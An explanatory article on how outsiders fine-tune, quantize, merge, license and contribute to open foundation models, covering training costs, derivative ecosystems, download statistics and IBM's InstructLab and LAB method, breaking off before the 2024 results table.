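# How outside communities improve open foundation models: tuning, alignment and release

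## Open foundation models and the ways outsiders improve them

An open foundation model is a large AI model whose trained weights anyone can download, run and change. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "foundation" for models that learn from broad data and that others can adapt to a wide range of tasks. Companies and research institutes build the large ones, because building one from scratch costs millions of dollars. Improving one costs far less, and people with no tie to the maker do it constantly. They add a language that the model handles badly, shrink it to run on a laptop, or train it for one kind of work. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models, now hosts more than two million, according to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026).

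### Weights, pre-training and post-training

A language model works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for each possible next token. The weights are the numbers it uses in that computation. Olmo 3 32B, developed by the Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit in Seattle, has 32 billion weights.

Training sets a model's weights. In pre-training, the developer feeds in web pages, academic papers and code, compares the model's guess at each next token with the actual one, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. This process repeats over trillions of tokens. The resulting model continues text fluently but does not reliably do what a person asks. For example, it may respond to a question by writing more questions.

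Post-training makes a pretrained model usable. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further on prompts paired with good answers. Preference tuning follows, using judgements of which of two answers is better. Many developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever produced the attempts that scored well.

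The Allen Institute has published unusually full accounts of what each phase cost. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report about 47 days of pre-training on up to 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, then about nine days of post-training for the first reasoning version. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, break the work down in GPU hours (one chip running for one hour). The dollar column below uses Ettinger and colleagues' assumed price of $2 per GPU hour. The "Instruct" version answers directly, and the "Think" version writes out long reasoning first.

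| Stage of Olmo 3 32B | GPU hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 1,050,287 | $2.1 million |
| Supervised fine-tuning, Instruct | 647 | $1,300 |
| Preference tuning, Instruct | 775 | $1,600 |
| All post-training specific to Instruct | 7,128 | $14,000 |
| All post-training specific to Think | 96,561 | $193,000 |

Fine-tuning takes less compute than pre-training mostly because it uses far fewer tokens. Training compute grows roughly with the number of weights times the number of tokens, and the Instruct fine-tuning used about 1.7 billion tokens, compared with 5.5 trillion in pre-training. For the smaller Olmo 3, which has 7 billion weights, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts all post-training data at 45 billion tokens, under 1% of the 5.93 trillion used in pre-training. This is enough because the model has already learned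 the language and most of the knowledge, and post-training mainly draws out and directs what it has learned.

The rows with low totals leave out some of the computing, though. The Instruct version started from a checkpoint (a saved state of the weights) that the institute had already fine-tuned on reasoning examples for about 18,000 GPU hours. The rows also count only the final runs. Morrison and colleagues found that trials, failed runs and searches for good settings took 82% of the project's computing, and 97% of the computing for preference tuning. An outsider who copies a published recipe can skip much of that search, but probably not all of it, since Ettinger and colleagues had to search for the best settings again for each base model. Even the final runs in the Think row are beyond most hobbyists. The model's attempts in reinforcement learning averaged over 10,000 tokens each, and generating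 them took 87% of the energy in that row.

Some outsiders go further and continue the pre-training. The SEA-LION project, for example, adapted Meta's 70-billion-weight Llama to Southeast Asian languages. *Buy versus Build an LLM*, a 2026 decision framework for governments, reports that this took 200 billion more tokens, millions of instruction examples and about 76,000 GPU hours. At $2 per GPU hour, the computing would cost about $150,000, which a university or ministry can afford but most individuals cannot.

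### Open-weight and open-source models

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, even if its maker withholds other parts of it. For example, the Chinese company Alibaba has released the weights of Qwen 3 but not its pre-training data.

An open-source model comes with its weights, its code and enough information about its data for others to study and rebuild it, all under a free licence. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI that requires enough information about the data that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". Olmo 3 is meant to be open in this way, and its data, code and intermediate checkpoints are public.

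Many people use "open source" for both. OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026) says that the term's meaning in AI is unresolved and that the Initiative's definition did not gain support, and notes a shift in vocabulary towards "open weight". Many degrees of disclosure also exist between the two.

People who have only a model's weights can improve it only by training it further from its final state. With Olmo 3, they can also start from a checkpoint from the middle of training, or search the training data for the source of a fault. The Open Source Initiative's conclusion that open weights limit outsiders to "superficial fine-tuning" seems too strong, given that SEA-LION trained an open-weight Llama on another 200 billion tokens. But the Initiative has a point about diagnosis, because nobody outside Meta can find the documents that caused a fault in Llama and retrain without them.

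### Derivatives and how people make them

A derivative is a model made by changing another model's weights. One example is the Southeast Asian Llama, whose makers trained Llama further. Further training is the most direct method and can change every weight.

An adapter is a lighter alternative, in which the original weights stay fixed and the fine-tuner trains a small set of added ones. In the common form, each large table of weights *W* becomes *W* + *UV*, where *U* is tall and narrow and *V* is short and wide. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If *U* has 32 columns and *V* has 32 rows, together they hold 262,144, or 1.6% as many. *U* starts at zero, so at first the adapted model behaves exactly like the original. A typical adapter gives an image generator a particular drawing style. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) found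 that people who customised the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 mostly retrained it in full, and that adapters became more common with each later version.

Quantization means storing each weight with fewer bits, which rounds the weights and makes the model somewhat less accurate. Olmo 3 32B uses 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight, so its weights fill about 64 gigabytes. At four bits they would fill about 16 gigabytes, which fits on a good consumer graphics card.

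Merging combines the weights of several models into one without training on their data. The simplest method averages the corresponding weights. The Olmo team ran one stage of training twice in parallel and merged the two resulting models. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) distinguishes fine-tuned models, which have one parent model, from merged models, which have several.

Any further training risks catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities as it learns something new. A model tuned only on legal contracts might, for instance, get worse at arithmetic. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) put mathematical reasoning models through extra rounds of tuning, and one of those rounds made every model lose most of its accuracy.

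### Upstream and downstream

An outsider can improve an open model upstream, by contributing to its next version, or downstream, by changing a copy and publishing it as a separate derivative. An upstream contribution, such as a set of examples that the base developer accepts and trains on, benefits everyone who downloads the new version.

Changes to weights nearly always go downstream, because a derivative needs no permission beyond the licence and no place in anyone else's training schedule. The drawbacks come later and largely affect other people. Suppose one group improves a model's Swahili and another its arithmetic. A user who wants both improvements will find them in two separate models. When the base developer releases a new version, both groups must redo their work or stay with the old one. The AI Alliance, an association of companies and universities, says on its *InstructLab* page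 that contributions to language models appear as forks, meaning copies that are developed separately, and that users have to pick whichever fits best. Derivatives also start with the base developer's choices, including the bad ones.

Contributing improvements to the base model avoids scattering them across separate versions, but it requires a base developer who wants the contribution, can check it and will pay for the training run. Such developers have been rare. InstructLab, which took such contributions for IBM's Granite models, has since archived its main repositories. Developers do update their own models. For example, the Allen Institute ran Olmo 3's reinforcement learning for another 21 days and released the result as Olmo 3.1. But outsiders have no routine way to take part in these updates.

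### Why a change to weights is not like a software patch

Open-source programmers have had a routine for reviewing and merging each other's changes for decades. Suppose a booking program wrongly turns away customers who are exactly 18. A contributor copies the code, changes "over 18" to "18 or over" in one line, and proposes the change. The maintainer checks what the line does, runs the project's automatic tests and merges it. Git, the program that most developers use to track versions, automatically combines edits to different parts of a file, but a person has to resolve edits that conflict.

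A maintainer can't review a change to a model's weights by reading it. Ordinary training updates every weight at every step, as *Building Machine Learning Models Like Open Source Software* points out in Communications of the ACM, so a fully fine-tuned copy of a 32-billion-weight model contains 32 billion slightly different numbers. A reviewer who saw one weight change from 0.0131 to 0.0128 would learn nothing useful, because a single weight rarely stands for any one fact or rule. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2023) note in *Git-Theta* that Git's standard extension for large files can report only that two checkpoints differ.

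Combining changes is also hard. Two people who fine-tune the same model both alter the same weights, so their edits conflict. Averaging the two sets of weights sometimes works, but it can degrade the result when the contributors trained on different kinds of data, which is when people would most want to combine their changes.

Tests also help less with models than with code. A test can check whether a function returns the right value, but a model has to be judged on whether it is "'acceptable' in some form, not whether it is 'correct'", according to the software researcher Christian Kästner, quoted in the Communications of the ACM article, and dozens of tasks may bear on whether it is acceptable.

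Kandpal and colleagues tried to close part of this gap with Git-Theta, an extension to Git that treats a checkpoint as a collection of weight tables. It stores only the tables that changed, which saves a lot of storage, lists which ones they were, and merges versions by a rule the user picks, such as averaging. A maintainer can then see that a table in the twelfth layer changed, but not whether the model got better at Thai or more likely to give dangerous advice. An adapter is the closest thing to a patch because it is a small separate file that a user can add or remove, but its numbers are just as hard to interpret.

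Training data, unlike weights, is readable. A maintainer can check a proposed question and answer against a source and reject it, much as with a line of code, so a contributor who wants to improve the original model does better to offer examples than weights. However, the effect of adding an example is less predictable than that of changing a line of code. After retraining, the model may not learn the new fact, or may lose an old one.

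### Who does what

Seven roles recur in this work, and one person or company often fills several.

| Role | Work | What the next person gets |
|---|---|---|
| Base developer | Pre-trains the model and usually post-trains it | Weights and a licence, sometimes data and code |
| Data contributor | Writes, corrects or collects examples | A dataset |
| Fine-tuner | Trains the weights further, or trains an adapter | A derivative |
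| Quantizer | Stores the weights in fewer bits and in formats that common programs read | A smaller file |
| Evaluator | Tests the model and compares it with others | Scores and reports of failures |
| Platform | Hosts the files and records which model came from which | A page and a download |
| User | Runs the model | Complaints, requests, sometimes tools and data |

IBM's Granite 3.1 shows how a model passes from its base developer to quantizers and fine-tuners. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced its documented descendants on Hugging Face, where IBM had posted it. Eighteen derivatives came directly from IBM's model, thirteen made by quantizers and five by fine-tuners. By the time of the count, the family had 146 derivatives across five generations. Only two of the five fine-tunes had descendants, and one had many more than the other,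 so most of the later derivatives trace back to a single fine-tune. A fault in that model could have reached all its descendants.

This tree includes only models, so it leaves out people who contribute datasets or evaluations. Lee and colleagues found such contributors on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run open models on their own machines. Members shared datasets, evaluation frameworks and software for running models, and many had started as users with a problem to solve.

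Quantizers are easy to overlook, but they reach a great many people. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that three groups that mainly repackage other people's models accounted for over 22% of Hugging Face downloads of models less than a year old. Someone who downloads a quantized Granite 4 model is running a file that IBM did not make and very likely never tested.

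## Choosing a model to build on

Fine-tuning can improve a base model's Thai or its legal writing, but it does not make the model smaller or loosen its licence. Checking the requirements in order and dropping candidates along the way leaves only a handful of models to test, which is slow work.

### Task and language

Some tasks don't need a chatbot. According to Hugging Face's spring report on open models (2026), people use models with a few hundred million weights for search, tagging and document processing, and models with a few billion for coding and reasoning. A charity that wants to sort incoming letters by topic would waste money on a model with 70 billion weights.

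Overall rankings are a poor guide to choosing a model for harder work because open models perform unevenly across tasks. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news account of Hugging Face's fall report, says that two leading open models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, each solved 69% of the tasks in a software engineering benchmark. On a benchmark of scientific work, most open models scored below 10%, while the closed model GPT-6 Astra scored 63%.

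Builders need to check which languages a candidate model supports, particularly when it is a derivative of another model. In their study of 1.86 million models, Laufer and colleagues found that large base models tend to list many languages, while their fine-tuned descendants list only one or a handful, with a strong drift towards English. Of the models that listed any language, over 75% listed English and 4.4% listed Chinese, the second most common. These figures come from uploaders' labels rather than tests, and some uploaders may not have copied the parent's list. Still, a builder who needs Swahili is probably safer with the original model than with a popular English fine-tune of it, since training on English alone can weaken a model's other languages.

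A quick test is to count tokens. If a model splits a Thai sentence into three times as many tokens as its English translation, the model will take about three times as long to write the Thai, and long Thai documents may exceed its input limit.

### Size and hardware

Available memory limits the size of the model you can use. At four bits per weight, Olmo 3 32B takes 16 gigabytes, while Kimi K3, which has about 2.8 trillion weights, takes 1.4 terabytes, enough to fill nearly 60 graphics cards with 24 gigabytes each. Running a model also takes some memory for the text it is processing.

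Fine-tuning a model takes much more memory than running it. In a common setup, full fine-tuning needs about 16 bytes per weight: two for the weight itself, two for its gradient (the direction in which to change it), and twelve for the optimizer, which calculates how far to move each weight. A model with 8 billion weights therefore needs about 128 gigabytes to fine-tune but only 16 to run. An adapter avoids most of the extra memory because only the small tables of weights it adds need gradients and optimizer data.

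Many recent large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion at a time. It takes about as much computation per token as a 37-billion-weight model, but all 671 billion weights have to be in memory, because the next token may use different ones. Model names often include both numbers. For example, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 35 billion weights, of which about 3 billion are active.

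Most downloads go to small models. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 prominent open language models and found that those under 10 billion weights had about 75% of the downloads. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业*, a Chinese account of Hugging Face's summer 2026 report, puts models under one billion weights at 83% of all downloads. But that count includes models that only turn text into numbers for search, which Lambert and Brand left out. There are also far more small models than large ones. Comparing only popular models, Hugging Face's spring report found that those with 1 to 9 billion weights had about four times the downloads of those above 100 billion.

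### Pretrained or instruction-tuned

Developers often publish two versions of a model, one after pre-training and one after post-training. They usually call the first "base" and the second "Instruct" or "chat". A derivative model can start from either version.

The instruction-tuned version already follows requests, holds a conversation and refuses some dangerous questions. A builder with a few thousand examples usually does better to start there, because that is enough data to adjust these behaviors but unlikely to be enough to reproduce them all. The pretrained version suits a builder who has much more data, such as a group adding a new language, or whose task is not a conversation. If the output should be a bare table row, for instance, an instruction-tuned model may keep adding a polite introduction.

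Download counts are a poor guide to whether to build on a model's pretrained or instruction-tuned version, because many people download a model only to run it. By Lambert and Brand's count in May 2026, the pretrained Llama 3 8B had 42.3 million downloads and the instruction-tuned version 42.0 million, while the instruction-tuned version of the smallest Qwen2.5 had twice as many as the pretrained one. Where a family includes a small model, developers can compare the two versions with little compute by fine-tuning both on a sample of their data.

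### Licences

A licence sets out what others may do with a model. Four kinds cover most cases.

| Type | Examples | Allows | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | Apache 2.0, MIT | Use, changes, redistribution and sale | Keep the licence text and copyright notices |
| Copyleft | GPL 3.0, CC BY-SA 4.0 | Use, changes, redistribution and sale | Publish derivatives under the same licence |
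| Custom community licence | Gemma, Llama | Most uses, including commercial ones | Respect the maker's banned uses and pass the terms on |
| Non-commercial | CC BY-NC 4.0 | Use, changes and redistribution | Credit the maker and make no commercial use |

Apache 2.0 is slightly more demanding than MIT because it requires people to mark the files they changed, but it also grants rights to contributors' relevant patents. Custom licences have no standard terms, so each needs a full reading. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1, for example, requires the names of derivatives to begin with "Llama". It also requires companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model to request separate permission.

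A model with no licence is risky to build on, because copyright law normally reserves any right the owner has not granted. According to 华尔街见闻's account of Hugging Face's summer report, 30% of the US models above 20 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 had no clear licence, 41% had custom terms, and 29% used Apache or MIT. Of 178 Chinese models in the same size range, 81% used Apache or MIT, which is a practical reason to build on them.

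Licences cause the most trouble when the maker of a derivative picks a new one. A Gemma licence quoted by Laufer and colleagues requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement, and it bans using the model for sexually explicit content, such as "sexual chatbots". Suppose a hobbyist fine-tunes that Gemma model on romance novels and selects the MIT licence when uploading the result. A start-up sees that this licence allows use "without limitation" and sells an erotic companion app built on the model.

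The hobbyist can put an MIT licence on their own work, such as the training script, but can't remove Google's conditions from the weights Google made. With the MIT label, the hobbyist offered the start-up rights that weren't theirs to give. The hobbyist broke Google's agreement by leaving it out, and the start-up is now selling a use that Google forbids. It is harder to say whether Google would win against a company that never saw the terms, partly because it is unclear how far copyright protects weights, but a small company probably can't afford to fight the case in court.

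The hobbyist should have published the model under the Gemma terms. The start-up should have followed the links back to Google's original and read the licence at every step, because a restriction on any model in the chain also applies to the models derived from it. For a merged model, every parent needs this check. Under the usual reading of the licences, nobody can lawfully publish a merge of a CC BY-SA model and a CC BY-NC model, because the first requires a licence that permits sale and the second forbids sale.

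Laufer and colleagues compared the licences in 320,065 pairs of parent and child models and found that 15% of the pairs had different licences. Most changes were from restrictive to permissive licences, and Gemma licences most often became Apache 2.0 or MIT. They suggest that the appeal of openness outweighs the fear of enforcement. Carelessness could produce a similar pattern, though, because over 60% of the licences listed for models are permissive, and people who choose a familiar licence without checking the parent's will mostly choose one of those. The 15% figure is also not the rate of violations, since a change may be lawful and a child with the same licence as its parent may be repeating the parent's mistake.

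### Tooling and training data

A model with a new design may need changes to the training library, the program that runs it and the tools that convert its files. Until someone makes these changes, a derivative is hard to train and even harder to share. It helps to check first that the training library supports the model and that people can run the result on their own machines.

People who run models on home computers often use GGUF, a file format for running quantized models with programs such as llama.cpp. According to 华尔街见闻, the number of models on Hugging Face grew by 21.5% in the first seven months of 2026, while the number declaring GGUF support grew by 464%. Few developers of the ten largest model families publish GGUF files, so volunteers do most of the conversion, and they favour popular models. People download GGUF versions of Qwen about 39.6 million times a month, more than five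 times as often as GGUF versions of Llama.

Training data comes last here only because few models are released with it. With the data, a builder can check how much Swahili a model was trained on, or whether test questions were in the training data. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none with the data recipe that the open-source definition requires. Longpre and colleagues found that the share of downloads going to models with disclosed, available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

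Some models are still released with their training data. A public consortium in Switzerland has released a national model with its data and training code, and Olmo, from the Allen Institute (Ai2), is another example. In August 2026, Ai2 (2026) announced that Hugging Face would roughly triple Ai2's storage to nearly two petabytes and lift the usual limits on download speed. Builders who may have to explain a model's behavior have good reason to accept a somewhat weaker model if its data is public.

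### What other builders choose

Builders have changed their favourite base model twice in about two years. Lambert and Brand counted new derivative models each month and found that in December 2023, 57% were built on models from the French company Mistral. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024. Alibaba's Qwen rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, when Meta's share was down to 11%.

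Qwen's main advantage seems to be its range. Alibaba publishes models of many sizes and updates them often, so a builder can try an idea on a small model and then move to a larger one. Quality matters too. Lambert and Brand point out that a small lead in performance can turn into a large lead in adoption, because people take the best available model by default. Qwen is much less dominant among the largest models, those above 250 billion weights, where DeepSeek has 47% of the downloads.

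The ranking depends on what is counted. Lambert and Brand looked only at language models, but an image generator, FLUX.1-dev, had the most direct derivatives of any single model in Laufer and colleagues' wider data.

Popularity has some value as evidence, since a widely used model has had more people finding its problems. But raw downloads favour small models and old ones. Lambert and Brand correct for this by dividing a model's downloads, a given number of days after release, by those of the tenth-ranked model of similar size at the same age:

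RAM(*m*, *t*) = *D*(*m*, *t*) / *C*₁₀(*b*, *t*)

Here *D* is the number of downloads of model *m* after *t* days, and *C*₁₀ is the download count of the tenth-ranked model in its size group *b*. Qwen3.5-4B had 2.4 million downloads after 30 days, compared with 500,000 for the tenth-ranked model, so it scored 4.8. OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS 120B scored about 20 after 180 days, so its success was more unusual.

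Very few models get any of this attention. In Hugging Face's summer data, 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5% of models received 99.2% of all downloads. In its spring report, Hugging Face puts the top 200 models' share at 49.6%. That is probably a mistake, because Longpre and colleagues give the same percentage for 2,875 models, which they gathered by taking the top 200 in each of 265 weeks.

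Concentration by company is not new either. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had between 40% and 60% of downloads, and their share then fell as independent developers arrived. Economists often measure concentration by adding the squares of all market shares, which gives a number from near 0 to 1. Qwen's 69% of new derivatives contributes 0.48 by itself. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 0.18.

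### Why the counts disagree

In an emailed statement in August 2026, Alibaba claimed that Qwen had over 300,000 derivatives (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*). Hugging Face had just reported 151,448 in its summer report, quoted by Constellation Research. Other counts from the same year differ from both.

| Date | Qwen derivatives | What the count covers | Source |
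|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Over 113,000 | Models in the Qwen family tree | Hugging Face |
| March 2026 | Over 200,000 | Every model that tags Qwen | Hugging Face |
| August 2026 | 151,448 | Qwen-based models on Hugging Face | Constellation Research |
| August 2026 | Over 300,000 | Not stated | Rai |
| November 2026 | Over 170,000 | Models built on Qwen | 凤凰网 |

Hugging Face's narrower counts are consistent with each other. Its summer report gives a growth rate of 180 to 210 derivatives a day, and the increase from August to November was about 170 a day. Alibaba's number looks more like a broad count. If the models that merely tag Qwen grew at the same rate as the rest, there would have been about 268,000 by August. Derivatives on ModelScope, Alibaba's own platform for sharing models, could account for the remainder. This is a guess, because Alibaba didn't explain how it counted.

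Lambert and Brand count more strictly than either. They ignore models with five downloads or fewer and leave out copies that only convert a model to GGUF or to MLX, a format for Apple computers. Their 69% is also a share of one month's new derivatives, so it doesn't directly measure the total accumulated over the years. Google is still a serious rival in that total, with 82,506 derivatives.

All these counts rely on a tag in which the uploader names the base model. Some uploaders leave it blank or name the wrong model. The counts also miss models that are never uploaded, such as a version of Qwen that a bank fine-tunes for its own staff. A model trained from scratch on Qwen's answers may pick up some of Qwen's habits and errors, but it has no base model to tag because it contains none of Qwen's weights.

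Download counts don't show how many people use a model. Hugging Face counts each request for a model's files, so an automated software test that downloads a model every night adds to the count each time, while a company that downloads it once and serves millions of customers from its own copy adds only one. The small search model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 had 1.55 billion downloads in the first seven months of 2026 but has only 5,156 likes, a gap that reflects heavy automated use.

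Longpre and colleagues reduce the problem by counting each user once a day and, for many comparisons, ignoring downloads of models more than a year old. They also have to decide whether to credit downloads of a derivative to its maker, which shows whose files people use, or to the developer of the base model, which shows whose work those files depend on. A builder comparing base models usually wants the second count.

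Records of actual use are scarcer. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, publishes how many tokens each one handles. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash rose from zero to 27.2% of the open-model tokens there within about a month, without a matching rise in downloads. Longpre and colleagues consider the service's users and selection of models too narrow to be a reliable guide. Lambert and Brand use OpenRouter's data alongside downloads and find that the broad trends agree.

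### Depending on one family

Building on the most popular model family is easier because someone has usually already written the training script, converted the files and explained the obscure error message. Adapters and merges generally need models derived from the same base model, so a popular base also gives a builder more to combine. Rai describes a feedback loop in which more users make more derivatives, which attract more users. The analyst firm theCUBE Research expects a family that covers every size to become a standard.

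The risk is that a single company makes decisions for everyone who builds on its models. Alibaba could stop publishing weights, stop releasing the sizes that small builders use, or set stricter licence terms for the next version. It could not revoke the Apache 2.0 licence on existing releases for anyone who complies with it, so builders would still have a working model, but it would slowly fall behind. A weakness in the base model is a more immediate problem, since it may reach thousands of products whose makers each believe they chose independently.

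Building on a Chinese model also carries a political risk. According to Hugging Face's spring report, Western organisations increasingly want alternatives to Chinese models, and government customers may refuse anything based on Qwen. Choosing a US model doesn't necessarily avoid this problem, because most of those above 100 billion weights that appeared in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones, according to 华尔街见闻. American models built from scratch include Nvidia's Nemotron 3 series, and in August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, which has roughly 30 billion weights, under Apache 2.0.

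The record so far suggests that builders can switch from one model family to another. Mistral and Meta each had around half of new derivatives and lost most of that share within about two years. A builder who switches can reuse the training data and tests, but not the adapters or fine-tuned weights, which fit only the model they came from. It therefore makes sense to keep the training examples in a format that doesn't depend on one model's prompt layout, and to run the tests occasionally on a second family. If the second family does nearly as well, switching mostly means paying for another training run.

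## Submitting knowledge and skills to a shared model

Builders usually end up with a separate copy of somebody else's model. InstructLab, which IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat launched in May 2024, is the fullest attempt so far to let outsiders improve one shared model instead. Contributors submitted a few examples of good answers as text. The project planned to check these examples, have a larger model write many more like them, retrain the shared model on the results and publish the updated model.

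IBM (2024) wanted to make contributing to a language model "as simple as contributing to any other open source project". Dolfi and Chen (2024) said in *InstructLab and document AI* that InstructLab would make outside contributions "additive" instead of leaving them in incompatible models.

### Writing and testing a contribution

The project's instructions from May 2024 use rhyming as their example of a skill. The contributor writes a file called `qna.yaml` with a one-line description of the task, a username and at least five questions with answers. One question is a request for five words that rhyme with "horn", answered with "warn, torn, born, thorn, and corn". A second file, `attribution.txt`, lists the source and its licence. Both go into a folder in the taxonomy, a public tree of folders sorted by subject. InstructLab used the folder names when prompting the larger model, so a skill in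 the wrong folder could produce the wrong examples.

A knowledge contribution also needs a document. In the project's example, a contributor who wants the model to know the results of the 2024 Oscars copies the Wikipedia article into her own repository, points to the exact version, and writes questions that the article answers. At launch, InstructLab took knowledge from only 50 contributions, all based on Wikipedia, and contributors had to register first. It didn't accept mathematics, reasoning or coding, according to the project's October 2024 FAQ.

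Contributors could test a change before submitting it by running the project's command-line tool on a laptop with about 32 gigabytes of memory. A contributor asked the model the questions, confirmed that it answered badly, generated extra examples, trained the model on them and asked again. This test was only a rough guide to the result of a production build. The default model in Red Hat (2024), a walkthrough for new users, is a quantized version of Merlinite, which IBM had already tuned. According to InstructLab (2024), a production build had to start from an untuned, unquantized base model and needed several graphics chips.

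The laptop version also trained an adapter instead of all the weights. Dolfi and Chen's slides show that it generated data with a simplified form of Self-Instruct, an older method that InstructLab's own was meant to improve on. InstructLab warned users that the laptop version gave a "low-fidelity approximation". If the model rhymed better after training on a contributor's laptop, the contributor had some evidence that the examples made sense, but little about how they would affect the shared model.

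### Review

A contributor who was satisfied with the trial opened a pull request, GitHub's form for proposing a change. Volunteers or staff called triagers reviewed it first, and a second team, the approvers, made the final decision on whether to merge it.

Much of the triagers' work resembled code review. They checked the format, the number of examples and the folder, and looked for personal information and abusive content. InstructLab's *Triaging contributions* also told them to reject answers obviously written by a chatbot, answers that skipped the reasoning, and skills the model already had. The most important question, listed among the "subjective" ones, was "Do we think that the model could actually be improved by the examples?" Triagers had to answer it from experience, because nobody had trained a model on the examples yet.

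After a pull request passed manual review, InstructLab generated a trial batch of synthetic examples from it and sent the contribution back if the batch was poor. This helped reviewers confirm that the rhyming file produced sensible questions about rhymes, but they still didn't know whether a model trained on those questions would rhyme better or get worse at something else.

### How a few examples become a large dataset

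Five examples are far too few to change a model reliably. InstructLab expanded them with a method called LAB, short for Large-scale Alignment for chatBots, which Sudalairaj, Bhandwaldar and colleagues (2024), in *LAB*, developed at IBM. It starts from a taxonomy with three branches:

- **Knowledge** holds documents and questions about them, sorted by type of document and then by field.
- **Foundational skills** are mathematics, coding, language and reasoning. IBM took the examples from existing public datasets.
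- **Compositional skills** combine the other two. To write a company-wide email about last quarter's results, for instance, a model has to understand profit and loss, do some arithmetic and write formally.

Each branch divides until it reaches a leaf, which is a single task with its examples. LAB generates data one leaf at a time. This is its main difference from Self-Instruct, which draws examples at random from the whole pool.

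Suppose a pool has 1,000 tasks, one of them rhyming, with five examples each, and every prompt to the teacher model contains three examples. If the examples are drawn at random, about one prompt in 330 includes a rhyming example, and about one in two billion contains only rhyming examples. Nearly every prompt therefore mixes tasks, such as a rhyme, a tax question and a recipe. Given such a mixture, the teacher tends to write the kinds of question it was already most likely to produce, so rare tasks get few examples. LAB instead fills prompts from one leaf at a time, such as rhyming, so each task gets its share.

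The argument is plausible, but Sudalairaj and colleagues support it with a diagram rather than an experiment. They didn't report a comparison in which the same teacher wrote the same amount of data with and without the taxonomy. Data sampled by leaf is also only as varied as the taxonomy. If contributors submit forty kinds of poem and nothing about spreadsheets, the data will contain many poems and little or nothing about spreadsheets.

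For skills, the teacher then works through four stages, with a different prompt for each:

1. It writes new questions in the style of the leaf's examples.
2. It rereads the questions and drops any that are off-topic, harmful or beyond what a language model can answer.
3. It answers the remaining questions, using one prompt for precise subjects such as science and another for creative work such as role-play.
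4. It scores each question and answer from 1 to 3, and the pipeline filters out the bad ones. Wrong or unsafe answers get 1, correct but brief ones 2, and full explanations 3.

The same model writes the data and grades it, so it may miss its own mistakes. For example, the rhyming file gives "door" as a rhyme for "poor", which is right in some English accents and wrong in others. A teacher model that follows this example could write hundreds of rhymes for one accent and then approve them all.

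IBM used Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model from Mistral, as the teacher. Many rival methods used GPT-4, which was stronger, but IBM's choice avoided a common restriction, since makers of closed models typically forbid people to use the models' output to improve other models.

Knowledge needs a different approach, because a teacher model can't write accurate questions about a subject it never learned. LAB gives the teacher the source document and the contributor's examples, and has it write questions and answers from the text. The teacher then checks that each answer is faithful to the document. This lets a model learn the contents of an obscure technical manual, for example, even if no existing model has learned them. But the check compares answers only with the document, so any error in the document ends up in the training data.

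### Training in phases

LAB trains a model on knowledge first and compositional skills second. Training on skills alone in the second phase would risk catastrophic forgetting, so LAB mixes examples from earlier phases into later ones, a technique called replay. For example, training on email writing still includes questions about the Oscars, so it continues to correct the model's errors on both.

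Sudalairaj and colleagues tested the method on two base models. Labradorite-13b started from Meta's Llama 2 13B, and Merlinite-7B from Mistral 7B.

| Phase | New data | Replayed data | Samples | Passes, Labradorite | Passes, Merlinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, step 1 | Knowledge with short answers | None | 630,000 | 5 | 4 |
| Knowledge, step 2 | Knowledge with long answers, foundational skills | Step 1 | 230,000 | 7 | 4 |
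| Skills | Compositional skills | Steps 1 and 2 | 550,000 | 7 | 7 |

Training updates the weights once per batch, and both models used batches of 3,840 samples. The number of updates in Labradorite's first step is therefore:

630,000 samples × 5 passes ÷ 3,840 samples per batch ≈ 820 updates

This is a small number of large updates. Each one averages over thousands of samples from different tasks, which makes it steadier because no single task can shift the weights far. The team also started the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, at zero and raised it slowly. The listed warm-up is 385 for Labradorite and 800 for Merlinite. If these figures count updates, Labradorite's warm-up took nearly half of its first step. Merlinite's was longer than its entire first step of roughly 656 updates, so it may never have reached its full learning rate there.

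Developers commonly lower the learning rate almost to zero by the end of training, but the team found that doing this between phases made the next phase unstable. They also preferred earlier checkpoints to later ones with slightly higher scores, because the earlier ones performed better on other tasks.

Sudalairaj and colleagues don't say how much old data they replayed, although this is an important setting. Fewer samples are listed for the second step than for the first, so either the counts leave out replayed data or the team replayed only part of it. They say that starting with knowledge gave significantly better results than other orders, but they don't publish those results. Anyone repeating the method would have to find both the replay amount and the order by trial.

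### The 2024 results

The team compared each model with other tuned versions of the same base model. MT-Bench uses a strong model to grade conversations out of 10. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, are scored as percentages.

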